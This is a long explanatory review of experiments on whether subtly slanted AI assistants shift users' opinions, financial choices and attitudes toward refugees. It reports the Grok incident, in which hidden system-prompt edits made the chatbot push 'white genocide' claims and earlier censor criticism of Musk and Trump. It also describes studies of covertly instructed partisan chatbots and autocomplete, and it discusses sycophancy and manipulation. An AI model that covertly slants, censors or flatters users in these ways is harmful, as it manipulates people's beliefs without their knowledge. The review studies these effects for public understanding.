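# Can subtle bias in AI assistants move their users? Evidence on spending, saving, politics and views of foreigners

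## What is a subtle bias in an AI assistant, and what would count as being moved by it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry on conversations in ordinary language. People use them to plan meals, look for jobs, think about money and read up on candidates before an election. Sometimes an assistant's answers have a slant, meaning that they lean consistently toward one option, opinion or group, whatever the cause. Experiments have tested whether a slant changes what users buy, save, believe or feel about other people, and the reported effects vary widely in size.

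The best-known case of slant in an AI assistant is a crude one. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI ran on the social network X, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics, and Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, made at about 3:15 that morning, had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". SpaceDaily reported that the company promised to publish Grok's instructions, change its review process and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

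Users noticed at once when Grok raised South African politics in an answer about baseball. Three months earlier, xAI had blamed its staff for an instruction to Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus … was 'unauthorised'* (2025). Such an omission is harder to notice because nothing in the answer looks out of place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes the more general worry that a chatbot could shift its users' views without their noticing, merely by stressing some sources or arguments over others.

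### Where a slant comes from

An AI assistant is built on a language model, and its answers can become slanted through training or through the system prompt. In training, developers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts a vast collection of text well, then adjust them again using examples and ratings of good answers. A bias in the text, or in the tastes of the people who rate the answers, can remain in the finished model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator (the company offering the assistant) places ahead of every conversation. The model processes these instructions together with the user's question, and the user normally never sees them. An operator can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, for every user at once, without retraining the model, and xAI says someone did this to Grok.

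A latent slant is one that comes from training and that nobody asked for in the conversation. An instructed slant is one that an operator adds on purpose, usually through the system prompt. Either kind is commercial if somebody earns money from it. A shop can write "recommend our own brand first" into a system prompt, and a developer could in principle train a model to favour a partner's products. Slants that come from training are harder to trace than those in a system prompt, which is a text that somebody could publish. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society at Johns Hopkins University, points out in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources, so outsiders can hardly know which biases shape the answers.

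Suppose a user asks what to do with a $1,200 tax refund. Here are three invented replies.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Neutral | It depends on what you have already. Paying off card debt saves you the interest. If you have no cash for emergencies, the refund could start a fund. If both are in order, spending it on something you want is a reasonable choice too. |
| Favouring saving | A refund is a good start for an emergency fund. With $1,200 set aside, a car repair need not go on a credit card, and the money can earn interest in the meantime. You could also spend some of it. |
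| Favouring spending | A refund is a good moment for something you have put off. You would use a better mattress every night, and a trip gives you something to look forward to for months. You could also save some of it. |

The reply favouring spending contains no false statements. Its slant comes from what the writer picked, what comes first and how much room each option gets. Saving appears only in the last sentence, with no reason attached. Readers can't tell from the wording where the slant came from. It might come from training on a web full of advertising, a line in a system prompt or a deal with a mattress company. A user who sees one reply also has nothing to compare it with. To find the slant, somebody has to ask the assistant the same questions repeatedly and watch for changes, which is the kind of independent audit that Velez and colleagues recommend.

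The neutral reply may not be neutral, because it puts debt first. Many financial advisers would call anything else bad advice, so a slant is not necessarily a fault, and a consistent lean toward saving may serve most users well. Experimenters mostly do not need to decide exactly what counts as neutral, because they compare two versions of an assistant.

A model with no lean can also give uneven answers. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter, as he spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, ChatGPT listed four positions from the record of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. For her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, it wrote that less material was public and that it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence. This was careful, but it left Johnson with much more detail about Capito than about her challenger.

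Batista worries that a chatbot may select facts that reinforce whatever the user already leaned toward, so that people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Researchers call this habit of pleasing the user sycophancy. It pushes different people in different directions, so it is not a slant in the sense above, and an experiment that averages over everyone could miss it entirely.

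### Persuasion, manipulation and nudging

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper based on experiments with about 10,000 people, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Within persuasion, it distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion means being open about the goal and offering facts and reasons that the other person can examine and reject. A manipulator gets around the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. Deception is the form of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. The paper treats nudging, which changes how options are laid out (the "choice architecture"), as related to manipulation but distinct from it. Coercion, which restricts the options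 by force, is also distinct.

In the tax refund example, listing the savings account first is a nudge, arguing openly that the user ought to save is rational persuasion, and inventing a deadline after which banks will refuse deposits is deception. The slanted replies in the table are harder to classify. Their facts are true and the user is free to weigh them, as in rational persuasion, but if an operator ordered the slant, the goal is hidden. A slanted selection of true facts seems to be a form of misrepresentation, at least where the operator has a stake in the outcome, because people rely on the assistant to do the selecting and cannot scrutinise a consideration that never appears. The opposing argument, that no answer is ever complete and users know it, seems weaker. Nobody directs a latent slant at anything, so it is not persuasion under the DeepMind definition, although it might move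 a user just as far.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate two harms. In their view, manipulation always does process harm, even when it fails, because it tries to subvert a person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action and is worse off for it. European law is mainly concerned with outcomes. As the paper describes it, the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A slant that costs each user twenty dollars would probably fall below that bar, but Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. They call their own measure of outcomes "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulation, because they can't tell from a changed mind which kind of influence changed it.

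### Four ways of being moved

A person who reads the reply favouring saving might afterwards do any of the following:

- rate saving as more important in a survey;
- say that they intend to put $300 of the refund aside;
- put more of a real $10 bonus into savings when the researchers offer a choice between savings and a shopping voucher;
- have more money in the bank six weeks later.

Headlines tend to call a change in survey answers, intentions, incentivised choices or later behaviour "influence", but each can occur without the others. Participants lose nothing by changing a survey answer, so they may give the one they think the researchers expect, which is called a demand effect. Stating an intention doesn't commit them to anything either. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered voters were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates,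 but this is based on what people in May expected to do by November. An incentivised choice changes what participants are paid or receive, so they can lose something by trying to please the researchers, though the sums are usually small and the choice comes minutes after the conversation. Most people care most about behaviour weeks later, which is the hardest to observe. Studies that follow up after some weeks often repeat the survey question, which shows whether an opinion lasted but not whether anybody acted on it.

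Akbulut and colleagues measured several of these separately in a single session. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then decided whether to make a commitment in principle, and then whether to commit money.

### How an experiment isolates the slant

The simplest comparison, between people who use AI and people who do not, would be nearly worthless. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, a report on a Gallup poll, finds that among Americans who had looked for financial guidance, 21% of the financially stressed had used AI tools, compared with 15% of those whose finances supported the life they wanted. AI users might therefore have less in the bank even if no assistant had cost them any money.

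Random assignment removes this problem. Researchers let chance decide who gets the slanted assistant and who goes into the control group, so that the two groups are alike on average in income, politics, temperament and everything else that nobody thought to measure. A later difference between them then comes either from the assistant or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how much luck to expect. Much depends on what the control group receives. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that also favoured one side, while Velez and colleagues gave theirs the same assistant with unmodified instructions. A comparison with biased cards shows what conversation adds to biased text, which is a different quantity from the total effect of a slant. (People assigned to a slanted assistant may also never happen to meet the slant, a complication with its own statistical remedies.)

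Researchers usually report the difference in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how far answers in a sample typically fall from their mean. For example, if ten people in a control group rate a policy from 1 to 5 and answer 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, their mean is 3. The squared distances from the mean add up to 18. Dividing by nine (one less than the number of people) gives 2, and the square root of 2 is an SD of about 1.41 points. If the ten people with the slanted assistant average 3.5, the effect is 0.5 divided by 1.41, or 0.35 SD. An effect of this size could come from five of those ten people each rating the policy one point higher than they otherwise would have.

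This is close to the conversion in Velez and colleagues' data. On their five-point scale, the 0.36 SD effect of one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued its case equals 0.49 points, and the 0.034 SD effect of eight weeks with a covertly slanted assistant equals 0.05 points. An average shift of 0.05 points could come from, for example, one person in twenty moving one step or one in forty moving two. Effects measured in SDs are only roughly comparable across samples, because the SD is smaller in a group that largely agrees. In a group with an SD of 0.7, the same 0.49-point shift would count as 0.7 SD.

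Chance matters more when effects are smaller. With ten people in each group, chance alone typically produces differences of about 0.6 points, more than the half-point effect in the example. With a thousand in each group, it typically produces differences of about 0.06 points. A half-point effect is then easy to detect, but a shift of 0.05 is still hard to tell from chance unless the researchers recruit even more people or account for what each participant thought beforehand.

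### How often people ask about money and politics

About half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports that the poll behind Kemp's figures on financial guidance was conducted in the spring among adults aged 21 and over. Three-quarters of Americans had sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those had used AI, or about one adult in seven. Among those from the two youngest adult generations who sought guidance, about one in four had used AI. Few of these users seem to rely on it blindly, since only 3% of adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

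Fewer people use chatbots for news and politics. Pew found that 13% of adults get news from chatbots. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% of people call AI their main source. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 Americans in March, 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, and 24% said they use them to check something they had seen or heard.

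Counts of actual conversations give much smaller figures than surveys do. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyzes data that Claude's developer, Anthropic, released for April and May 2026. It puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations, with only 3% of those ending in advice or a recommendation. In Anthropic's own count for the last week of September, which Velez and colleagues cite, 0.51% of conversations were about elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These counts are compatible with the surveys, because someone who asks about politics in only one of every two hundred conversations still counts as a political user in a survey. The share also depends on how broadly politics is defined. Conversations that touched on politics, policy or social issues in any way made up 5.75% in the same September week. Claude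 may not be typical of AI assistants, either, since Pew found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT and about one in ten or fewer use Claude.

Velez and colleagues built an AI assistant and paid people to use it. Everyday money and work topics made up 4.5% of the conversations, economic problems 1.8%, immigration 0.3% and abortion 0.04%. If people use other assistants for a similar mix of topics, a slant about household money could come up in about fifteen times as many conversations as a slant about immigrants.

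## Can a slanted assistant shift political opinions in one sitting?

Politics seldom comes up when people use an assistant, so researchers studying political slant have to raise the subject themselves. They have people write, chat or read about an issue with a slanted assistant, then ask their opinion a few minutes later. The answers usually shift toward the slant, mostly by 0.1 to 0.4 SD. It is harder to determine what these shifts mean about the people who gave the answers.

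### Writing with slanted autocomplete

Autocomplete predicts how a sentence might continue and suggests the next words, as many email programs now do. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, built a slanted version with GPT-3, a model now several generations old. They showed 1,506 Americans a mock-up of a Reddit discussion and asked them to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw a suggestion whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word with the tab key. The suggestions praised social media for about half of this group and criticised it for the rest.

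Jakesch and colleagues slanted GPT-3's suggestions with a hidden instruction, placed before the participant's text, to explain why social media is good (or bad). This was too weak when a participant argued firmly for the other side, because the suggestions then followed the participant's view. The researchers added a second instruction just before the participant's last sentence, and raters then judged 86% of the full-sentence suggestions to support the intended side. The researchers call the result "latent persuasion", but they slanted the suggestions deliberately and strongly, to learn how far such a tool could move people.

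Participants who wrote with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side, a shift of 0.5 SD. Haste explains part of this, since people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted most, but those who took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.34 SD. In the survey that followed, 45% of those whose assistant had praised social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The praising assistant shifted survey answers toward its side by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD, less than half the shift in what people wrote.

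The control group had no assistant, so comparing it with the other groups can't separate the effect of the slant from other effects of autocomplete, such as interrupting a writer's train of thought. This is a minor problem here, because two assistants that differed only in their slant moved people in opposite directions, and their users ended up about 0.4 SD apart. A bigger weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because they feared that people who had just stated a view would feel bound to it. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had believed before the task, and found that the assistant had shifted even these recollections, by 0.14 SD.

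Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people. They published them in Science Advances in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, and Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, another had autocomplete from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote unaided. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete users ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than the people who wrote alone. If answers were spread about as widely as in Velez and colleagues' data, that is around a third of an SD.

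The fixed list moved people less than the autocomplete did. If slanted suggestions worked only by supplying arguments, the list should have done about as well, so Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the effect arises because people build the slanted views into their own writing. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded only that added information does not fully explain the influence. That seems safer, because the groups differed in timing, and probably in attention, as well as in who ended up writing the argument down. Participants read the list before they began, whereas suggestions appeared mid-essay, when people were looking for the next thing to say.

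About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions moved too. They may have put the suggested points into their own words, but accepting suggestions can't have persuaded them. They are also unlikely to have agreed with the assistant from the start. In the 2023 experiment, participants who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same held here, the people who accepted nothing began further from the assistant's view than the control group, and simply comparing the two groups would understate the shift.

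In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier. GPT-4 supplied writing suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants who saw these suggestions shifted their opinions toward the side the suggestions favored, whether or not the researchers warned them about the slant. The control group's opinions did not shift.

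### Talking it over with a partisan chatbot

Someone who chats with an assistant can question it, argue back or change the subject. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. A hidden instruction told it to respond as a "radical left US Democrat", a "radical right US Republican" or a "neutral US citizen". The partisan versions were also instructed to avoid words such as "liberal" or "Republican" and not to speak in the first person, so their slant was extreme but disguised. The control group got the neutral chatbot, which isolates the effect of slant better than a control group with no assistant would.

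In the first task, participants discussed two topics on which few people have firm views. One was a topic that liberals tend to favour (either multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking), and the other was one that conservatives tend to favour (either covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, or a foreign policy in which the country acts alone). Participants rated each topic on a seven-point scale before and after exchanging at least three messages about it with the chatbot. Most used the chatbot like a search engine, with four out of five opening by asking what the topic was and only about 6% asking for its opinion.

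The table gives the effect of each partisan chatbot compared with the neutral one. Positive numbers are shifts to the right and negative numbers are shifts to the left. The three figures marked with an asterisk could easily be due to chance.

| Topic and participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative topic, Democrats | −0.85 | +0.98 |
| Conservative topic, Republicans | −0.79 | +0.19* |
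| Liberal topic, Democrats | +0.01* | +1.44 |
| Liberal topic, Republicans | +0.20* | +1.42 |

The numbers are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. A coefficient of 0.98 means that the odds of a larger move to the right were about 2.7 (e^0.98) times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one. Dividing the coefficients by 1.8 gives a rough equivalent in standard deviations, which is between 0.4 and 0.8 for the five clear effects.

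These figures probably overstate the influence. They are expressed in SDs of the change in opinion, which usually varies less than opinion itself, so the same shift produces a larger figure. The groups were also small. Each cell of the table compares about 50 people with about 50 others, so an effect has to reach roughly 0.4 SD to be distinguishable from chance. Experiments of this size miss small effects, and their estimates of the effects they do detect tend to be too large.

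Fisher and colleagues attribute the missing effects to ceilings. Republicans who already favoured covenant marriage had little room to favour it more. On the liberal topics, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties to the left, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. Perhaps a plain description of a law against wildlife trafficking is enough to make most people like it. The two largest differences are between people who had talked to the conservative chatbot and people whom the "neutral" one had pushed left, so part of each difference may come from the neutral chatbot's push.

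In the second task, participants played a mayor who divides money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, got the chatbot's comments, talked it over and made a final decision. Democrats who had the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave most of this to veterans. Republicans who had the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and welfare by 3.4, mainly at the expense of public safety. In both cases, about $8.40 of every $100 moved to the other party's usual priorities. The changes to education were still clear in both groups when compared with the neutral chatbot's results, as were the Democrats' extra money for veterans and the Republicans' cut to public safety. The other four changes were smaller or less certain.

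People moved against their own party's lean, which surprised Fisher and colleagues because earlier research had found political beliefs hard to shift. The choice of topics makes this less surprising. A Democrat has no party loyalty to defend on the Lacey Act, and the budget was imaginary. Nearly half of the participants in the budget task asked the chatbot what it thought of their split, and people who ask for advice often take some of it. Those who disagreed with the chatbot also had further to move. (According to the paper's discussion section, people shifted even more when the chatbot shared their politics, but in its results the largest budget changes came from people whose chatbot took the opposite side.) No one warned participants that the chatbot might be against them, either. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison,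 2026), an experiment on economic misconceptions, found that such a warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%.

Fisher and colleagues had a newer model label the budget conversations to find out how the partisan chatbots differed from the neutral one, and checked a sample by hand. They found no clear difference in persuasion techniques. All versions appealed to values and to authority, oversimplified consequences and repeated themselves. But both partisan versions differed clearly from the neutral one in which aspects of the budget they brought up. The conservative chatbot, for example, talked more about security and safety. The slant was thus mostly in the selection of topics, as it was in the invented replies about the tax refund.

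Chatbots also move people's opinions without partisan instructions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six widely used models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They told the models to act as discussion partners but didn't tell them to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals, 65 in all, and the rest chatted about travel. Among those who discussed US political issues, 44% said the chat had changed their views, and their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That average counts moves in either direction, including the random variation when people answer the same question twice, so it can't be compared with the net shifts in the other experiments.

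Hewitt and colleagues compared the net shifts with those from deliberative polls, events at which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chats as well, but the travel group showed no such pattern. Because balanced information also shifts opinions, a shift after a chat is poor evidence of slant. The six models had very similar effects, so either none of them has much of a slant on these proposals or they share one. The experiment can't show which, because it compared the models only with each other and with a chat about travel.

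### Reading an accurate summary

Measuring a latent slant requires an outside text for comparison, and *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia. Its 1,912 participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a 1968 campaign by American students who wanted universities to teach the histories of people of colour. Some read summaries from Wikipedia and others read summaries by GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024. All the summaries were factually accurate. After each one, participants answered questions on related current issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use curricula to advance social justice.

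GPT-4o wrote three versions. For the default version, the researchers asked it to write as a historian and teacher, with no political lean, so any slant was latent. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of political opinions taken from survey data, so the slant was instructed. They scored readers' answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default version, 3.67 after the liberal one and 3.36 after the conservative one. Compared with Wikipedia, the latent slant moved readers left by 0.14 SD and the liberal instruction moved them left by 0.28 SD, while the conservative instruction moved them right by 0.13 SD.

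On these numbers, GPT-4o's default accounts of history had half the effect of deliberately liberal ones. Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o framed many similar events in a liberal way even when it wasn't told to write as a historian.

The estimate for the latent slant is uncertain, though. When Shu and colleagues divided the readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default version had no detectable effect in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh the evidence for an effect against the evidence for no effect, moderately favoured no effect in each group. If the default summaries moved readers by a tenth of a point overall, they should have moved at least one group by about that much. The instructed liberal version had a more consistent effect, moving all three groups to the left by similar amounts. The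 conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline either. We can't tell from a gap of 0.14 SD between two sources which of them leans, and a reader who thinks Wikipedia leans left will conclude that GPT-4o leans further left still. Comparing GPT-4o only with itself avoids this problem. Relative to the default version, the liberal instruction moved readers by 0.10 points and the conservative instruction moved them by 0.21 points in the other direction. The conservative instruction had the larger effect, as one would expect if the default already leaned liberal and a liberal instruction could add less.

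### How the effects compare

| Experiment | Kind of slant | Control group | Shift in survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, autocomplete | Instructed | No assistant | 0.19 to 0.22 SD |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, autocomplete, first experiment | Instructed | No assistant | Nearly half a point out of five, perhaps 0.3 SD |
| Fisher and colleagues, chat on unfamiliar topics | Instructed | Neutral chatbot | From nothing to roughly 0.8 SD of opinion change |
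| Shu and colleagues, liberal or conservative summaries | Instructed | Wikipedia | 0.28 SD or 0.13 SD |
| Shu and colleagues, default summaries | Latent | Wikipedia | 0.14 SD |

Except for the small chat experiment, the studies that instructed an AI to slant its output found fairly similar effects. Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries ended up 0.31 points apart, or about 0.4 SD. Users of the two opposed autocomplete tools in 2023 were also about 0.4 SD apart. In one sitting, covert slant seems to have an effect close to the 0.36 SD found for Velez and colleagues' openly arguing chatbot, at least when the researchers choose the topic and the slant is strong.

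Evidence on latent slant is much thinner, consisting mainly of one comparison with one model and two historical events. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* reports that the study's researchers call the effects modest but think they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. A single-session experiment cannot test this. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell who worked on both autocomplete studies, worries more that many people using the same slanted model could together tip a population's position on a policy, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This could happen without anyone's opinion moving far, but the shifts would have to be real and last until people voted or otherwise acted on them.

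### A changed opinion, a new one or an echo?

All of these researchers infer from survey answers that the assistant influenced what people think. But people could also give the same answers because they want to please the researchers, had no opinion until that afternoon, or still have the assistant's phrases in their heads.

Jakesch and colleagues directly address the possibility that participants were deliberately playing along. They did not ask the main question immediately after the writing task. When they asked participants what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, and most participants noticed neither the slant nor its influence on them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues hid the main question among unrelated ones. Both teams answer the objection well. Fisher and colleagues' study is more open to it because they asked the same question before and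 after a short chat, which gives participants a fair hint of what the researchers hope to see.

An echo is harder to rule out, because it doesn't depend on the participant noticing anything. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three explanations that the autocomplete experiments cannot tell apart. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves (cognitive dissonance). They may look at their own essay and infer from it what they believe (self-perception). Or the assistant's arguments may be the first that come to mind when the survey appears (biased scanning). Under biased scanning the effect should fade as other thoughts return, whereas an opinion that someone has inferred from their own essay might last longer. Jakesch and colleagues found that posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence, and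 that the lean did not grow as the writing continued. If the arguments had been gradually persuading writers, the lean should have grown, so the steady lean looks more like people accepting the assistant's suggestions as they appeared.

Much of the evidence probably concerns new opinions. Fisher and colleagues chose obscure topics so that participants would have few settled views, and their results stayed the same when they looked only at people who had known nothing about the topic. They describe this as an effect on how opinions form. Probably few of Shu and colleagues' readers had a firm view on general strikes either. Shaping first opinions matters in practice, since people often ask assistants about things they do not know. But we cannot infer from the size of this effect how much an assistant could change the mind of someone who has thought about abortion for twenty years.

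The best evidence of changed opinions comes from the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Many people already have a view on the death penalty, and the participants had recorded theirs weeks earlier. Most would have forgotten their exact answer by then, so a wish to stay consistent with it or to show a change probably had little effect. Their opinions still moved toward the assistant's position, while the control group's did not. This makes it hard to argue that the assistant only supplied a view to people who had none. The experiment doesn't show whether the old opinions had been replaced or were only out of mind for a few minutes. Asking the same people again some weeks later could have shown which.

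## Can conversations with an assistant change views of foreigners and minorities?

Views of refugees differ from views of the death penalty or fracking because they concern people as well as policy, and they involve fear, sympathy and a sense of who belongs. Researchers have mostly expected views of an outgroup (people someone sees as outside their own group) to be hard to shift, because they are tied to religion, ethnicity and ideology. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a chatbot can shift some of these views a little, at least on the day of the conversation. In nearly all of these experiments, the chatbot talked openly about the group and was meant to increase sympathy, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of a covert or hostile slant.

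### Four ways to talk about refugees

Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, ran three experiments with 1,358 people in the UK and Kenya. They told participants that they would be talking to an AI, a small open model from OpenAI called gpt-oss 20b. Chance decided which conversation each participant had:

- The interview consisted of six rounds of open questions about the participant's own beliefs, with no new facts.
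- The empathy conversation invited participants, over six rounds, to imagine the fear, loss and uncertainty that refugees feel, again without facts.
- In the roleplay, participants spent twelve rounds as a refugee who has fled a conflict alone. The chatbot led them through scenes such as leaving home, crossing a border and meeting a first act of kindness.
- In the debunking conversation, the chatbot answered participants' concerns over six rounds with evidence such as statistics from the UN refugee agency.

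A control group chatted about cats and dogs, and another group read a flyer with facts about refugees. In the first UK experiment (554 people) and the Kenyan one (250 people), participants answered the same questions before and after. The table shows how many more points, out of 100, each group's answers rose than the control group's. Differences marked with an asterisk could easily be due to chance.

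| Conversation | Perceptions, UK | Support, UK | Policy, UK | Perceptions, Kenya | Support, Kenya | Policy, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | +1.6* | +2.9 | +1.0* | +0.1* | +5.5 | +0.9* |
| Empathy | +4.1* | +3.6 | +2.5 | −1.1* | +5.6 | +5.7 |
| Roleplay | +3.9* | +9.7 | +5.7 | +4.6* | +12.6 | +6.0 |
| Debunking | −0.4* | +1.1* | +1.3* | +4.6* | +6.9 | +6.4 |

In both Britain and Kenya, the roleplay raised support for refugees the most. The Kenyan result is useful because the country hosts more than 600,000 displaced people and the Kenyan participants had much more contact with refugees than the British ones. But the Kenyan sample was less than half as large as planned, and 88% of the participants were under 35.

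The flyer is a stricter comparison than a chat about pets. In the UK, people who read the flyer became 3.0 points more favourable to pro-refugee policies than people who chatted about cats and dogs, about half the roleplay's effect. Compared with the flyer, only the roleplay's effect on support remained clear in either country, at 7.5 points in the UK and 8.4 in Kenya.

The roleplay was also the longest conversation, but in Kenya its effect on support was the same after Bashardoust and colleagues adjusted for time spent chatting. A pleasant chat also doesn't seem to be enough. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) compared a chatbot that played a member of the other political party with one that discussed cats and dogs. Only the first made people warmer toward the other party, although an AI rater judged the second slightly more empathic.

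### More compassion, but the same fears?

Bashardoust and colleagues report that support rose while general perceptions of refugees stayed much the same. The names of the measures are a little misleading, because the six questions on perceptions are about threat and restriction. Three are about whether refugees take jobs and benefits, commit more crime than others or make terrorism more likely. The other three are about whether schools should exclude refugees' children, whether the border needs more protection, and whether the country should grant asylum to more people or fewer.

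The support questions cover how worried participants are about the challenges refugees face, how responsible they feel for supporting refugees, and how far they try to understand people from other backgrounds. Participants didn't have to offer money or time, so these questions measure something closer to compassion than to willingness to help. Policy endorsement covers five kinds of public aid, such as housing programmes and access to healthcare. A person can consistently feel more compassion for refugees and want the government to house them better while still wanting fewer of them to come.

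Bashardoust and colleagues think the results split because perceptions of refugees rest on broad worldviews, while support for particular kinds of help responds to humanitarian feeling. A simpler explanation is that the roleplay dealt with fear and hardship and never mentioned crime or jobs. But the debunking conversation gave people facts to counter their concerns, and in the UK it did not change perceptions. That favours the researchers' explanation, although participants who held no misconceptions had nothing to correct.

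The split is also less sharp than it looks. Relative to the spread of answers before the chat, the UK roleplay effects were 0.45 SD for support, 0.19 SD for policy endorsement and 0.15 SD for perceptions. The effect on support was much larger than the other two, which hardly differ. The effect on perceptions failed the significance test largely because it was measured less precisely (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 8.7 points).

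The support questions are also the easiest to answer in a way that pleases the researchers. After twelve rounds of imagining life as a refugee, people may be reluctant to say that they make little effort to understand others. The third experiment partly avoids this problem because its 554 British participants did not answer the questions on perceptions, support or policy beforehand, so they had no earlier answers to improve on. Right after the chat, the roleplay group scored 7.7 points (0.36 SD) higher on support than the cats-and-dogs group.

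### Two weeks later

In the third experiment, 521 people completed a follow-up after two weeks. The roleplay group still scored higher than the cats-and-dogs group on two of the three measures, but the uncertainty is large.

| Measure | Roleplay effect after two weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support | +5.9 | −0.2 to 12.1 |
| Policy endorsement | +9.6 | 0.7 to 18.5 |
| Perceptions | −3.4 | −10.9 to 4.2 |

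The interval for policy endorsement excludes zero, but Bashardoust and colleagues tested four conversations, and with four tests, one may well show an effect by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.07, above the 0.05 threshold they had set in advance. They describe the effects as weaker but in the expected direction, and say they cannot establish whether the shifts persist.

Oddly, the estimated effect on policy endorsement grew from 7.6 points right after the roleplay to 9.6 two weeks later. Both figures are probably noisy estimates of a similar or smaller effect, though people may have become more convinced as they thought the experience over. The estimates are noisy because the study compared different people instead of comparing each person with their earlier self, which makes small effects harder to detect. Bashardoust and colleagues calculate that they would need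 about 200 people per group to detect the effect reliably, compared with the roughly 90 they had. That calculation assumes the true effect equals the observed 0.31 SD. If it is half as large, they would need about four times as many people.

After two weeks, the roleplay was no longer clearly better than the flyer either. Its advantage was 1.6 points on support and 4.8 on policy endorsement, but both intervals extended well below zero.

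### Antisemitic beliefs, transgender rights and immigration

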